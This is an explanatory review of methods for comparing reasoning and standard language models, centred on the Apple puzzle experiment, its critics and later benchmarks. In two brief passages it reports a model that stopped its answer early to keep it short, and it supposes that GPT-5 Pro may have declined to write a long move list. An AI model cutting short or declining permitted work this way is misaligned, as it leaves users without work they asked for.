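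Equal token limits can also be unfair to the reasoning model. With 700 tokens, Ma and colleagues' model scored 51.3% on the AMC without thinking and 28.9% with it. The limit cut off the model's reasoning and forced an immediate answer, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would do with 7,000 tokens. At around 3,500 tokens, the model scored higher with thinking when it had one attempt, but lower when it had two or more.

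Token counts are also an imperfect measure of computation, especially when prompts differ in length. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, counted arithmetic operations instead. They asked small Qwen3 models which of two chatbot responses was better. Thinking raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 10.5 points and used 1.8 times the computation. Putting seven solved examples in the prompt, with thinking turned off, raised accuracy by 4.5 points and used 8.2 times the computation. Counting only output tokens would have missed most of the computation added by the examples.

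### Three baselines for the standard model

The size of the gap also depends on what the standard model may do before it answers. There are three common baselines:

- **Bare answer.** The model gives only its final answer, in a few tokens. This shows what it can do without written working.
- **Written steps.** The model works through the problem in ordinary text and answers once. This is the right baseline for asking what reasoning training adds to an ordinary chain of thought.
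- **Repeated attempts.** The model writes out its steps several times, up to the reasoning model's token budget. This tests whether one long attempt is a better use of computation than many short ones.

Reasoning training can look far more effective than it is when the standard model has to answer without writing out its working. In *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026), a standard Qwen3 model scored 7.4% when it wrote about five tokens per problem and 62.2% when it had room to write. Its thinking counterpart scored 74.0%, so written working accounts for about 55 of the 67 points between the thinking model and the standard model's lower score.

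When Lei and colleagues told models to give only the answer, accuracy fell by about 15 points on average on open-ended questions but stayed fairly stable on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Only about 40% of the open-ended responses followed the instruction, so giving only the answer probably lowers accuracy by more than this. Researchers therefore need to check whether models followed their instructions.

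A weak baseline also distorts the measured decline from easy to hard inputs, because easy problems need little step-by-step reasoning. In Jayarao and colleagues' results, the 4-billion-parameter model without thinking fell from 95.1% on ordinary chat comparisons to 60.1% on hard ones, a loss of 35 points. With thinking, it lost 17 points. Adding seven solved examples to the prompt reduced the non-thinking loss to 25 points, which removed more than half of the difference between the two losses.

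### Checking that the answer fits

A model can fail a long puzzle simply because it runs out of room. Shojaee and colleagues set a limit of 64,000 tokens and asked for every move in the Tower of Hanoi. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, put the cost at 10 tokens per move. The answer for N disks then takes about 10 × (2ᴺ − 1) tokens:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Tokens for two lists |
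|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 20,460 |
| 11 | 2,047 | 20,470 | 40,940 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 81,900 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 163,820 |

Puzzles with up to 12 disks fit within the limit. However, Shojaee and colleagues also told models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their thinking. A model that did this even once would have to write the list twice, and 12 disks would no longer fit. Lawsen notes that models tended to skip the full list while reasoning about large puzzles, so researchers have to read the transcripts to know which column applies.

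The revised version of the Apple paper leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks. The token limit cannot directly explain failures on much smaller puzzles, since the list of moves for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens.

### Unreadable answers, tools and faulty problems

Unequal token limits can cause problems on short tasks too. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on tasks such as counting the letters in a word, allowing 8,192 tokens with thinking and 2,048 without. For one model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, the "non-thinking" setting only stopped the reasoning from being recorded, so the model still reasoned under the lower limit.

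With four examples in the prompt, the scoring program could not read 37.7% of this model's answers in the non-thinking setting and 2.7% in the thinking setting. The model's average accuracy was 51.5% without thinking and 69.7% with it. On one task, counting the edits that turn one string into another, it scored 0% without thinking and 37.5% with it. Its recorded reasoning on that task averaged 1,555 tokens, so the lower token limit may well have cut off many of its answers. The 18-point difference in average accuracy is therefore poor evidence that thinking helps.

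The opposite mistake is to conclude that thinking makes no difference when the model may not have done any. Gemma4-31B scored almost the same in both modes on four of the six tasks, but the log shows an average of zero thinking tokens for it in thinking mode. The log also shows zero on several tasks for GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, so the log may be wrong.

Leaving out unreadable answers creates a different bias. Shojaee and colleagues analysed only responses in the requested format. If a model breaks the format more often on hard puzzles, excluding those responses makes its accuracy appear to fall less than it does. It is safer to count unreadable answers as wrong and report separately how many there were, along with how many answers hit the token limit.

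Both models should also have the same tools. A program that solves the Tower of Hanoi is short however many disks there are. Lawsen got one for 15 disks in under 5,000 tokens, while the full list of moves would take about 328,000. A model that can run code is therefore doing a different task from one that must write every move.

Contamination, when test problems or close copies of them appear in a model's training data, can look like an effect of difficulty. With equal token budgets, Shojaee and colleagues found little difference between reasoning and standard models on an older mathematics test, MATH-500. The gap was wider on the 2024 AIME and wider still on the 2025 AIME. The later tests may have required more reasoning, or less of their content may have been in the training data. People scored higher on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, so greater difficulty is a doubtful explanation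 for the wider gap in 2025. Writing or generating new problems at every difficulty level after both models have been trained avoids this ambiguity.

Every problem also needs a correct answer. A solver program should check each generated puzzle before it is used to test a model. This would have caught the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles in the Apple experiment. A person should read the problems written in ordinary language. *HOLogicBench* (2026) examined 52 selected pairs of answers with and without thinking, and 14 involved faults in the question or the marking.

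### When thinking lowers accuracy

Under these conditions, thinking does not always come out ahead. Larni and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-27B whether 800 strings were palindromes, which read the same in both directions:

| Examples in the prompt | Thinking off (%) | Thinking on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9 | 95.5 |
| 1 | 89.9 | 81.9 |
| 4 | 95.2 | 88.6 |

Thinking helped when the prompt contained no examples and hurt when it contained one or four. With four examples, the model recognised 91% of real palindromes without thinking and 77% with it. The scoring program could read every answer, so formatting was not the cause. But the two modes had different templates and token limits, so Larni and colleagues treat thinking as a setting users can choose, not as a controlled test of reasoning.

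Losses like these affect the measured decline. If thinking lowers a model's score on easy problems, the model may lose fewer points as difficulty rises without being any better on hard ones. *AdaptThink* (2025) compared one model with and without thinking under a 16,000-token limit. Thinking improved the success rate on fewer than half of the problems at difficulty levels 1 to 4, and helped notably only on challenging ones.

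Averages can hide such losses. *HOLogicBench* instead counts the problems that only the thinking mode solved and those that only the non-thinking mode solved. A 5-point gain on 100 problems could mean 5 new successes and no new failures, or 25 new successes and 20 new failures. In the second case, thinking would make the model solve different problems, and a researcher should check whether the new failures are mostly on easy ones.

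### A checklist for a fair comparison

- Use one model at several settings or two models from the same base, and list everything else that differs.
- Let the standard model write out its steps. Add repeated attempts if the claim is about efficient use of computation.
- Match budgets at each difficulty level, and report average tokens and attempts.
- Report pass@k as practical accuracy only when a checker is available.
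- Calculate the length of the longest correct answer, including any copies the prompt asks for, and leave room for working.
- Confirm from the transcripts that thinking was really on or off.
- Report unreadable and cut-off answers at each level, and give both models the same tools.
- Use new problems and verify that each has a solution.

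## The Apple puzzle experiment and the dispute over it

In June 2025, Shojaee and five colleagues at Apple published the best-known comparison of reasoning and standard models on harder problems. They used matched pairs of models, generated their own problems and checked every answer with a program, so they met more of the conditions above than most studies do. They found that reasoning models hold up to a higher level of difficulty than standard models but then fail just as completely. *The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered the result. Critics replied the same month that much of the failure came from the design of the test. The researchers later removed some of the disputed puzzles and answered the main criticisms in an appendix. The machine learning conference NeurIPS published a version of the paper in 2025.

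### From competition mathematics to puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues began with the mathematics tests discussed in the previous section. The reasoning models' advantage was wider on newer tests, though the conference version of the paper calls the gap on the 2024 AIME only "slightly" wider than on MATH-500. If some of the older problems were in the training data, a standard model could recall answers that it couldn't work out, which would narrow the gap on those tests. Human scores suggest that the 2025 AIME was easier than the 2024 one, but they are only a rough guide because different students take the exam each year. Existing tests could not show whether difficulty or exposure in training explained the wider gap, so the researchers turned to four puzzles whose size they could set.

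One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. To move n disks, a solver moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and moves the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

Checker Jumping starts with n red checkers, an empty square and n blue checkers in a row, and the two colours have to change places. A checker can slide forward into the empty square or jump forward over one checker of the other colour. Each of the 2n checkers has to travel n + 1 squares. Every red checker must pass every blue one, which takes n² jumps of two squares each. The remaining 2n squares are covered by sliding. The total is n² + 2n moves, or (n + 1)² − 1, which is 24 for four checkers of each colour.

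In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks, n in total, into a given order. In both, the number of moves needed grows roughly in proportion to n.

The experiment mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator carried out the listed moves and accepted an answer only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal, so one illegal move among hundreds made the whole attempt a failure. The solution did not have to be the shortest.

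Each puzzle had one fixed layout at each size, so the 25 attempts at that size measure how reliably a model solves a single problem, not how well it does across many. A score of 0 out of 25 is also compatible with a true success rate of up to 13%, by the Wilson interval.

### The three regimes

Shojaee and colleagues divided their results into three regimes. On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better, and their lead grew with puzzle size. On the largest, both kinds of model scored zero, though the reasoning models reached zero at larger sizes than the standard models did. The same regimes appeared in pass@k when the standard models could use as many tokens as the reasoning models, so repeated attempts did not help the standard models solve the largest puzzles.

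The second and third regimes have held up for the Tower of Hanoi. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on up to eight disks. The reasoning models did better than the standard ones, then collapsed too. No answer reached the 30,000-token limit. The evidence is thin because they did not repeat their trials, but the models were almost the same as those in the Apple experiment.

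The first regime, in which standard models do better on small puzzles, is less secure. Su and colleagues found no sign of this advantage, with reasoning models consistently ahead. Each of Apple's prompts also included an example to show the format, and these examples were complete solutions to the Tower of Hanoi with three disks, Checker Jumping with one checker of each colour, and River Crossing with two pairs. A model could score on those sizes by copying, so the smallest puzzles are poor evidence for the finding. It is still plausible, because other tests, such as the palindrome task of Larni and colleagues, show that thinking can lower accuracy on easy inputs.

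In a transcript that Shojaee and colleagues published, Claude with thinking got the two-pair river crossing wrong even though the prompt contained the answer. It rejected several legal first moves because it counted agents who were on the other bank. It then accepted a plan whose third crossing left an actor with the wrong agent.

### Fewer thinking tokens near the collapse

The reasoning models wrote more thinking tokens as the puzzles grew, then began to write fewer near the size at which accuracy collapsed, although they were mostly far below the token limit. The drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this pattern as a fundamental limit on how reasoning models scale.

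The pattern also appears outside the models Apple tested. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time. Tokens per request rose with the number of disks, then dropped once the model began to fail. They counted tokens per request because a run that fails early uses few tokens in total, however many it uses on each request. When two copies of the model worked on the puzzle together, token use stayed high even on puzzles the pair could not solve. The drop therefore depends on the set-up as well as on difficulty.

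The cause of the drop in thinking tokens is less clear. Apple told the models to list every move while thinking, so their thinking gets longer as disks are added, but only until they start to skip the list, as Lawsen notes they did on large puzzles. Skipping the list could by itself reduce thinking tokens, even if the models have no general tendency to reason less about harder problems. The drop was observed in several 2025 models, but the evidence doesn't establish that it is a fundamental limit.

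Shojaee and colleagues also extracted the partial solutions in Claude's thinking and ran them through the simulator. On small puzzles, Claude often found the right solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, the right solution tended to come late. With eight or more disks, almost none of the solutions in its thinking were right.

In one transcript of a two-disk puzzle, Claude found the three-move solution immediately and then repeated it six times. Shojaee and colleagues present this as wasted effort, but the transcript also shows that Claude repeated itself partly because the goal description seemed incomplete and it kept returning to what the description might mean.

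### When the prompt supplies the algorithm

Shojaee and colleagues also tested putting a solution method in the prompt for two of the puzzles. They expected this to help, since following a method should take less work than finding one. Accuracy did not improve meaningfully, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

For the Tower of Hanoi, the method was the standard recursive procedure, which the models had probably learned in training, so giving it to them would not help much. The result therefore suggests that the models had difficulty carrying out a long procedure without a mistake, which fits the failures that Dziri and colleagues and Sinha and colleagues found in other tasks.

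Critics had raised this point about familiarity, and Apple responded by repeating the test on Checker Jumping, which is less well known. For this puzzle, Apple gave the model a general search procedure that tries every legal move for every checker and backs up after a dead end. The procedure did not specify which move to make, so a model following it still had to search. The lack of improvement therefore does not show that the model failed to execute a known solution.

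*LEAD* (2026) uses a better design for this question. Its prompts give the optimal strategy for both puzzles and ask for each move and the resulting position. Researchers can then tell whether a model picked the wrong move or picked the right one but got the resulting position wrong.

### Why eleven moves can be harder than thirty-one

Claude with thinking solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. It failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and typically made its first mistake around the fourth. Reasoning models solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles of about 100 moves more than half the time but failed at much shorter river crossings and checker puzzles. Accuracy fell as solutions got longer within each puzzle, but solution length was a poor predictor of accuracy across different puzzles.

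Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models had seen fewer river-crossing problems in training, but they did not test this. Lawsen offered a different explanation, that the length of a solution measures how much a model has to write rather than how hard it is to choose each move. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule gives the next move, so a long solution is mostly repetition.

In Tower of Hanoi, a full stack of disks allows two legal first moves. In River Crossing, with three pairs and a two-seat boat, there are 21 ways to fill the boat for the first trip, and 12 of them break the rule about agents. A solver also has to look ahead, because a safe crossing may not lead toward a solution. Training data and the need for planning could both contribute to the difference in results, but Apple's experiment can't separate their effects.

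Lawsen objected to Blocks World for a related reason. The prompt Lawsen quotes required the minimum sequence of moves, although the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding a good one. It is NP-hard, which means that no known efficient method works in every case. A model that followed the instruction might have been working on a harder problem than the one being scored. The prompt printed in Apple's revised paper requires only a sequence of moves, but the paper's list of replies to critics does not address this objection.

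### River crossings with no solution

The clearest fault in the original experiment was that some river crossings were impossible. Under the rules, a two-seat boat can get at most three pairs across and a three-seat boat at most five, while a four-seat boat can get any number across. Shojaee and colleagues used two seats for two or three pairs and three seats for larger groups, so every puzzle with six or more pairs had no solution. Lawsen pointed out that a model would score zero on these puzzles even if it correctly said they were impossible.

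The revised paper leaves out the puzzles with six or more pairs, on the grounds that they need a four-seat boat and are therefore a different kind of problem. It also argues that the main finding survives, because most of the models had already collapsed at three pairs. This is correct, since the impossible puzzles were larger than the ones where those models collapsed and so did not cause the collapse. But only four sizes remain, and the boat grows from two seats to three between the second size (three pairs) and the third (four pairs). The four-pair puzzle is therefore not simply a larger version of the three-pair one, and the curve for River Crossing does not follow a consistent scale of difficulty.

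Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable river crossings, running each one ten times. The model easily solved the puzzles with two-seat and four-seat boats, including one with 100 pairs. It did worst, and used the most tokens, with a three-seat boat and four or five pairs. Its success with two seats suggests that the failure on the eleven-move crossing was a weakness of the models Apple tested, not of every reasoning model at the time.

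The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds. With four seats, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this moves everyone across in 197 crossings. Each pair stays together, so no crossing can break the rule. With three seats, two pairs do not fit in the boat, so the solver has to split pairs up and keep track of who is safe with whom. With three seats, at most five pairs can get across, and very few plans work. The number of pairs is therefore a misleading measure of difficulty, even within this puzzle, unless the boat size stays the same.

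### Output limits and accumulating errors

In a comment that credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, Lawsen's main objection was that models failed the Tower of Hanoi because the answers were too long. The token arithmetic in the previous section shows that a single list of moves fits within the limit for up to 12 disks. In a revised version, Lawsen accepts that most models collapsed well before that point, and argues instead that models stop early because the answer would be long, which the scoring program records as a failure of reasoning. One model's answer, which a Twitter user posted, broke off with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

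In its reply, Apple pointed to where the models made their first mistake. They typically went wrong around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks, and around move 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten. An answer that only stops early contains no wrong move, so early stopping can't be the main explanation for these failures, though it may account for some failures on the largest puzzles.

Another objection was that a small chance of error at every step makes failure on long answers almost certain. Language models choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Shojaee and colleagues reran R1 at a temperature of zero, which removes this randomness, and it did slightly worse. It failed at eight disks, where it had scored 18.2% at the usual setting, and at four blocks in Blocks World, where it had scored 44.1%. Neither percentage is possible with 25 attempts,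 so the number of attempts must have varied.

This shows that random token choice was not the only source of mistakes, but mistakes may still have accumulated, because errors unrelated to randomness compound in the same way. A model at zero temperature also gives nearly the same answer every time, so its score at each puzzle size is effectively based on one attempt.

The compounding rule predicts a collapse much like R1's without any sudden loss of ability. A success rate of 18.2% over 255 moves implies about 99.3% accuracy per move. At that accuracy, R1 would solve the puzzle 43% of the time with seven disks, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten. Shojaee and colleagues reported a collapse at nine disks, where 25 attempts would all fail about 43% of the time.

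However, a constant error rate does not explain why Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. If every move had the same chance of error, adding disks would not make the first mistake come earlier. Shojaee and colleagues treat this as a sign that models apply what they know inconsistently. The result also fits Zhao's finding that a longer problem makes its early steps harder.

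The reasoning and standard models also differed in how far they got before their first mistake, which scoring only complete solutions doesn't show. Averaged over all puzzle sizes, the reasoning models got further, but their results varied more. On some of the largest puzzles, where both kinds scored zero, the standard models occasionally got further.

### Solving the puzzle in smaller pieces

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether output length explained the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a small, fixed number of moves at a time, giving it the current position with each request. They ran ten trials of each puzzle size from three to ten disks. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, which is strong evidence that the output limit isn't the whole explanation. The comparison with Apple's results is approximate, because the researchers used a different model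 and had to estimate Apple's scores from its graphs.

Errors still accumulate across smaller requests, since a mistake in any of them makes the whole solution wrong. Smaller requests may also add some difficulty, because the model has to work out what to do next from a half-finished position, without the plan it was following before.

The version with two copies of the model did worse and began to struggle at four disks. The copies mostly got stuck in loops, undoing and repeating each other's work, and rarely made illegal moves.

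Su and colleagues found similar loops when models moved one disk at a time through a software tool. The tool blocked illegal moves and reported the position after each move, so the model did not have to keep track of the disks. Accuracy still collapsed with fewer disks than when the model wrote the whole solution at once. With eight disks, a model that returned to an earlier position repeated what it had done there about 40% of the time. But Su and colleagues gave the tool only to Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking and to DeepSeek-V3.1, so their suggestion that reasoning models might behave the same way is a guess.

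When Lawsen instead asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for code that solves the 15-disk puzzle, nearly all the answers were correct, though there were too few trials for a firm estimate. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such code is probably in the models' training data, and that they wanted to test reasoning, not whether a model can get the right answer with help. They compared their test to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand although software could do it instantly.

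Both sides have a point, because the tests measure different things. The models could write code that solves the puzzle for any number of disks, but they could not reliably list the moves themselves for eight or more. The code is enough for someone who wants the puzzle solved, but the move lists are the better test of whether a model can carry out a long chain of steps without mistakes.

### Reruns on newer models

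Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, repeated three of Apple's puzzles and added six others, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. They tested six reasoning models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. Including Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows some comparison with the earlier results. Across all nine puzzles, GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the weaker models.

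River Crossing changed the most. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro remained stable as the levels rose, while the other four models often failed from the second level on. In Checker Jumping, several models failed by the second level and nearly all had failed by the fifth or sixth, with GPT-5 Pro lasting longest. In the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 got through the fourth level. The best newer models fail later than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on most of these puzzles, but they still fail.

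The paper's details warrant caution. It reports results by level rather than by number of disks or pairs, so they are hard to compare with Apple's. It also has some careless errors. In one worked example, the task is to measure out four units of water with two jugs, but the solution ends with two units in one jug and five in the other.

The Tower of Hanoi result for GPT-5 Pro is especially hard to interpret. Utsho and colleagues say a model "collapses" when it gives no complete, readable answer within its token budget, which they did not raise for harder levels. GPT-5 Pro collapsed at the fourth level, although GPT-5 with thinking carried out over 2,100 steps in the adding task of Sinha and colleagues, more than an 11-disk puzzle needs. GPT-5 Pro may have lost track of the disks, run out of tokens or declined to write such a long list of moves. Lawsen raised the same ambiguity about the original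 experiment.

Utsho and colleagues did not test any standard models, so their results can't show whether the gap between reasoning and standard models has changed. None of the six models they tested is among the strongest available at the end of 2026. The puzzle sizes at which models collapsed in Apple's experiment are specific to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and are a poor guide to where a current model would fail.

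## Later tests with generated problems

The number of pieces was a poor measure of difficulty in some of Apple's puzzles. Later researchers looked for parameters closer to the work a solver has to do, such as how far it must search or how many inferences build on one another. By these measures too, reasoning models can usually solve harder problems than standard models before they fail, and the accuracy of the strongest does not always fall to zero within the range tested. However, some small models do worse with thinking turned on.

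### Lookahead in a small network

Rameshkumar and colleagues illustrate lookahead, the number of rounds of search needed to be sure of the next step, with a network of five one-way links: (2, 3), (4, 1), (3, 6), (5, 4) and (5, 3). The task is to get from node 5 to node 6. The first round of search reaches nodes 4 and 3 but does not show which is the right next step. The second round reaches node 1 from node 4 and node 6 from node 3, so the solver should go to node 3, and the lookahead is 2.

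The count stops once all remaining paths begin with the same step. If the goal were at the end of a long chain starting at node 6, the lookahead would be only 3 however long the chain was, because node 1 is a dead end and by the third round all remaining paths go through node 3. In a network that is just one chain, the lookahead is always 1. Lookahead therefore measures how hard it is to choose a step, separately from how many steps the model must write, which is the path length.

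This explains why the "hard" problems in the older benchmark, NLGraph, were easy. They are random networks of at least 26 nodes, in which any two nodes have at least a 30% chance of a link. A typical node has seven or more neighbours, so most nodes are only a step or two apart. For N nodes and link probability p, the average shortest path is about

(ln N − 0.577)/ln(pN) + 0.5.

With N = 26 and p = 0.3, this gives an average path length of 1.805, and larger or denser networks give less. The lookahead can't be greater than the path length, so its average is at most about 1.8. The problems in this set therefore need very little search. R1 scored 96% on them and V3 scored 79%. The other reasoning model tested, o3-mini, scored 99%, and GPT-4o scored 75%.

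### What happens at greater lookahead

The new benchmark, DeepRD, has 2,220 problems. The lookahead runs from 2 to 800, and 2, 4, 8 or 16 links lead out of the starting node, with ten problems for each combination. The benchmark also includes chains, which have only one way forward, with depths up to 1,536. A program shuffles the node numbers so that they contain no clues, and the model has to write out the whole path.

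As lookahead increased, every model's accuracy dropped abruptly and then reached zero. The two reasoning models, R1 and o3-mini, dropped at a higher lookahead than V3 and GPT-4o, at roughly 100 to 200, and sooner when there were more branches. The researchers could afford to run the larger o3 at only a few settings. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, it scored 10% with two branches and zero with more. These samples are small, so a score of 0 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 28% by the Wilson interval.

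R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their token limits, so those limits don't explain the reasoning models' collapse. Their token use even fell at high lookahead, as it did in Apple's puzzles. But V3 and GPT-4o hit length limits at many settings, so some of their failures may be answers that were cut off. DeepRD is therefore less reliable as a measure of how much longer reasoning models last than standard ones than as evidence that reasoning models collapse.

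It is also unclear how much of the collapse is a failure of search. The generator needs at least one node for every branch at every step of lookahead, so a problem with 16 branches and a lookahead of 100 has more than 1,600 nodes. The list of links grows with the lookahead, and finding the right link may become harder even if the search itself doesn't.

The chains provide some evidence for this. They require no choices, yet accuracy also fell quickly at large depths when the links were shuffled. When the links were in the order of the path, all models were nearly perfect. Rameshkumar and colleagues take this as further evidence that the models lack reasoning ability, not tokens. But the ordered and shuffled chains have the same length and answer, and differ only in how hard it is to find the next link.

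R1's transcripts also support this. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 transcripts, all at a lookahead of 300 or more, in which R1 wrongly concluded that there was no path. In 15 of them, R1 was partway through the search when it overlooked a link given in the prompt, and in 5 it missed one of the links out of the starting node. After the mistake, it usually continued correctly along the wrong branch. Of another 20 transcripts in which R1 gave a wrong path, 16 included a link it had invented.

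The adding task of Sinha and colleagues requires no search, since the instructions specify every step. R1 and GPT-5 with thinking still managed far more steps than V3. But V3 had to answer without a chain of thought, so the gap combines the effects of reasoning training and of writing out any working.

### Guessing the next step of a proof

Rameshkumar and colleagues also turned their networks into proof problems with made-up words. Each link becomes a rule such as "If someone is cetgu, they are imuack", and the model has to give only the next step in proving something about a named person. These prompts are longer than the lists of links, and the models failed at smaller lookaheads. R1 and o3 began to collapse at lookaheads between 10 and 64, which were still larger than those at which V3 and GPT-4o did.

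Accuracy settled at about one half with two branches and about one quarter with four, which is what random guessing would give, rather than falling to zero as before. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy because it answered in fewer than ten tokens on average and seems to have guessed more often. V3 wrote long justifications and scored lower. Without a correction for guessing, a standard model would appear the most robust to difficulty on problems it could not solve.

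### How hard real networks and proofs are

A collapse at a lookahead of 100 matters less if real problems rarely need that much lookahead. Rameshkumar and colleagues measured large real networks, including one built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. In that network and in a pooled set of 24 others, 99% of pairs of nodes have a lookahead of 100 or less, so most such problems are within the reasoning models' range. This counts every pair equally, though, and the questions people ask are not a random sample of pairs. Branching is less favourable, since about a quarter of nodes have seven or more links leading out and some have thousands.

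Proofs look harder by the same method. In a collection of written mathematical proofs, the median length is 16 lines and a quarter of the proofs have more than 32, the range where accuracy on the generated proof problems collapsed. The comparison is loose because a line in a proof is not equivalent to a round of search. A mathematician writing a 32-line proof usually does not have to look 32 lines ahead to choose the first line.

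The researchers also changed one line in each of the real proofs, for example by reversing an inequality, and asked the models to find the error. Accuracy dropped sharply for longer proofs. The models also reported errors in some unaltered proofs, which may be partly due to noise in the collection.

### The same models with thinking on and off

*ReEfBench* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains the best matched comparison among the newer tests. In each generated problem, a model must decide whether a conclusion follows from a list of statements about made-up categories. Difficulty is the number of layers of inference between the statements and the conclusion, from 3 to 11, with 100 problems at each level. The number of statements grows roughly exponentially with the number of layers, so each extra layer also makes the input much longer.

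Fu and colleagues tested 25 models, several of them with thinking on and off. These are the percentages correct for four of those pairs:

| Model | Thinking | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 7 | Level 9 | Level 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 100 | 100 | 97 | 98 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 100 | 100 | 95 | 56 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B | On | 98 | 97 | 90 | 39 | 14 |
| Qwen3-235B | Off | 97 | 92 | 74 | 23 | 7 |
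| Qwen3-32B | On | 98 | 100 | 74 | 20 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 93 | 94 | 68 | 16 | 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | On | 94 | 77 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Off | 90 | 54 | 35 | 13 | 2 |

Thinking delays the decline for Claude Opus 4.5. Between levels 3 and 9, the model loses 2 points with thinking and 44 without. Over the last two levels, it loses more with thinking (35 points) than without (24), because the decline with thinking has only just begun. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows much the same pattern.

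The benefit is smaller for Qwen3-235B. Its accuracy crosses 50% at about level 8.7 with thinking and level 7.9 without, a gain of less than one layer of inference. Qwen3-4B does better with thinking on easy problems but worse from level 6 to level 10, so its accuracy declines faster with thinking. At level 9 it solved none of 100 problems with thinking and 13 without, a difference too large to be chance. Fu and colleagues found that this model also wrote fewer tokens on the hardest problems.

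The results are harder to compare because models could write up to 24,000 tokens with thinking but only 8,000 without. Claude Opus averaged about 3,500 tokens with thinking and 1,400 without, even at level 11, so the limits probably had little effect on its scores. The scores near zero are also hard to interpret, because guessing whether a conclusion is true should do better. The weaker models may have failed to finish, or may have consistently rejected conclusions that do follow.

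Fu and colleagues mainly asked whether deep reasoning requires a lot of text. They recorded the depth of the deepest valid inference in each response. At level 11, Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking reached an average depth of 10.3. Qwen3-235B-thinking, a version of Qwen3 that always reasons, reached 10.5 but wrote almost five times as many tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 wrote about 6,000 tokens and reached only 4.8, so the length of a model's response is a poor guide to the depth of its reasoning.

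The paper also concludes that recent models reach nearly the same depth without long reasoning as with it, with gaps of under 10% in several pairs. It presents these gaps as results for level 11, but they match its averages over all nine levels. At level 11, Claude Opus 4.5 reached a depth 31% greater with thinking than without, not the reported 9%. The average gap is smaller because both modes reach the end of the easy problems.

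Qwen3-235B-instruct, the separate version that answers without a thinking phase, is a better case for the claim. It tied with the thinking version at 82% accuracy on level 9. At level 11 it used only a fifth as many tokens, but its accuracy fell to 30%, compared with 51% for the thinking version. A model can reach almost the full depth and still not get the answer, so models with similar depths can have quite different accuracies.

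### Separating the core from the filler

A problem's size can also be a poor guide to its difficulty, because much of a large problem may be irrelevant to its answer. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, sets its difficulty levels by how well models perform. An obvious measure of size grows from easy to hard in only 8 of its 15 types of puzzle, and in two types the harder puzzles are shorter. In one puzzle about tables, part of the difficulty comes from up to 11 extra columns that are irrelevant to the question.

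*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) controls the two parts separately. Its problems are lists of clauses such as "either a is on the Blue team or b is on the Red team", and the model must say whether all of them can be true at once. Each clause is also an implication, so this one means that if a is not on the Blue team, b is on the Red team. If a chain of implications leads from a statement to its opposite and another leads back, the clauses cannot all be true. The clauses in that loop are the core, and the researchers can add any number of filler clauses about other people.

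Adding filler to a core of fixed size significantly lowered accuracy in three of the four families of problem tested. In one family, a problem with 20 core clauses and 30 filler clauses could be easier than one with 50 core clauses. A scale based on the total number of clauses therefore combines the difficulty of the core with the difficulty added by filler. The researchers tested filler only on four reasoning models, so the result doesn't show whether it lowers the accuracy of standard models more.

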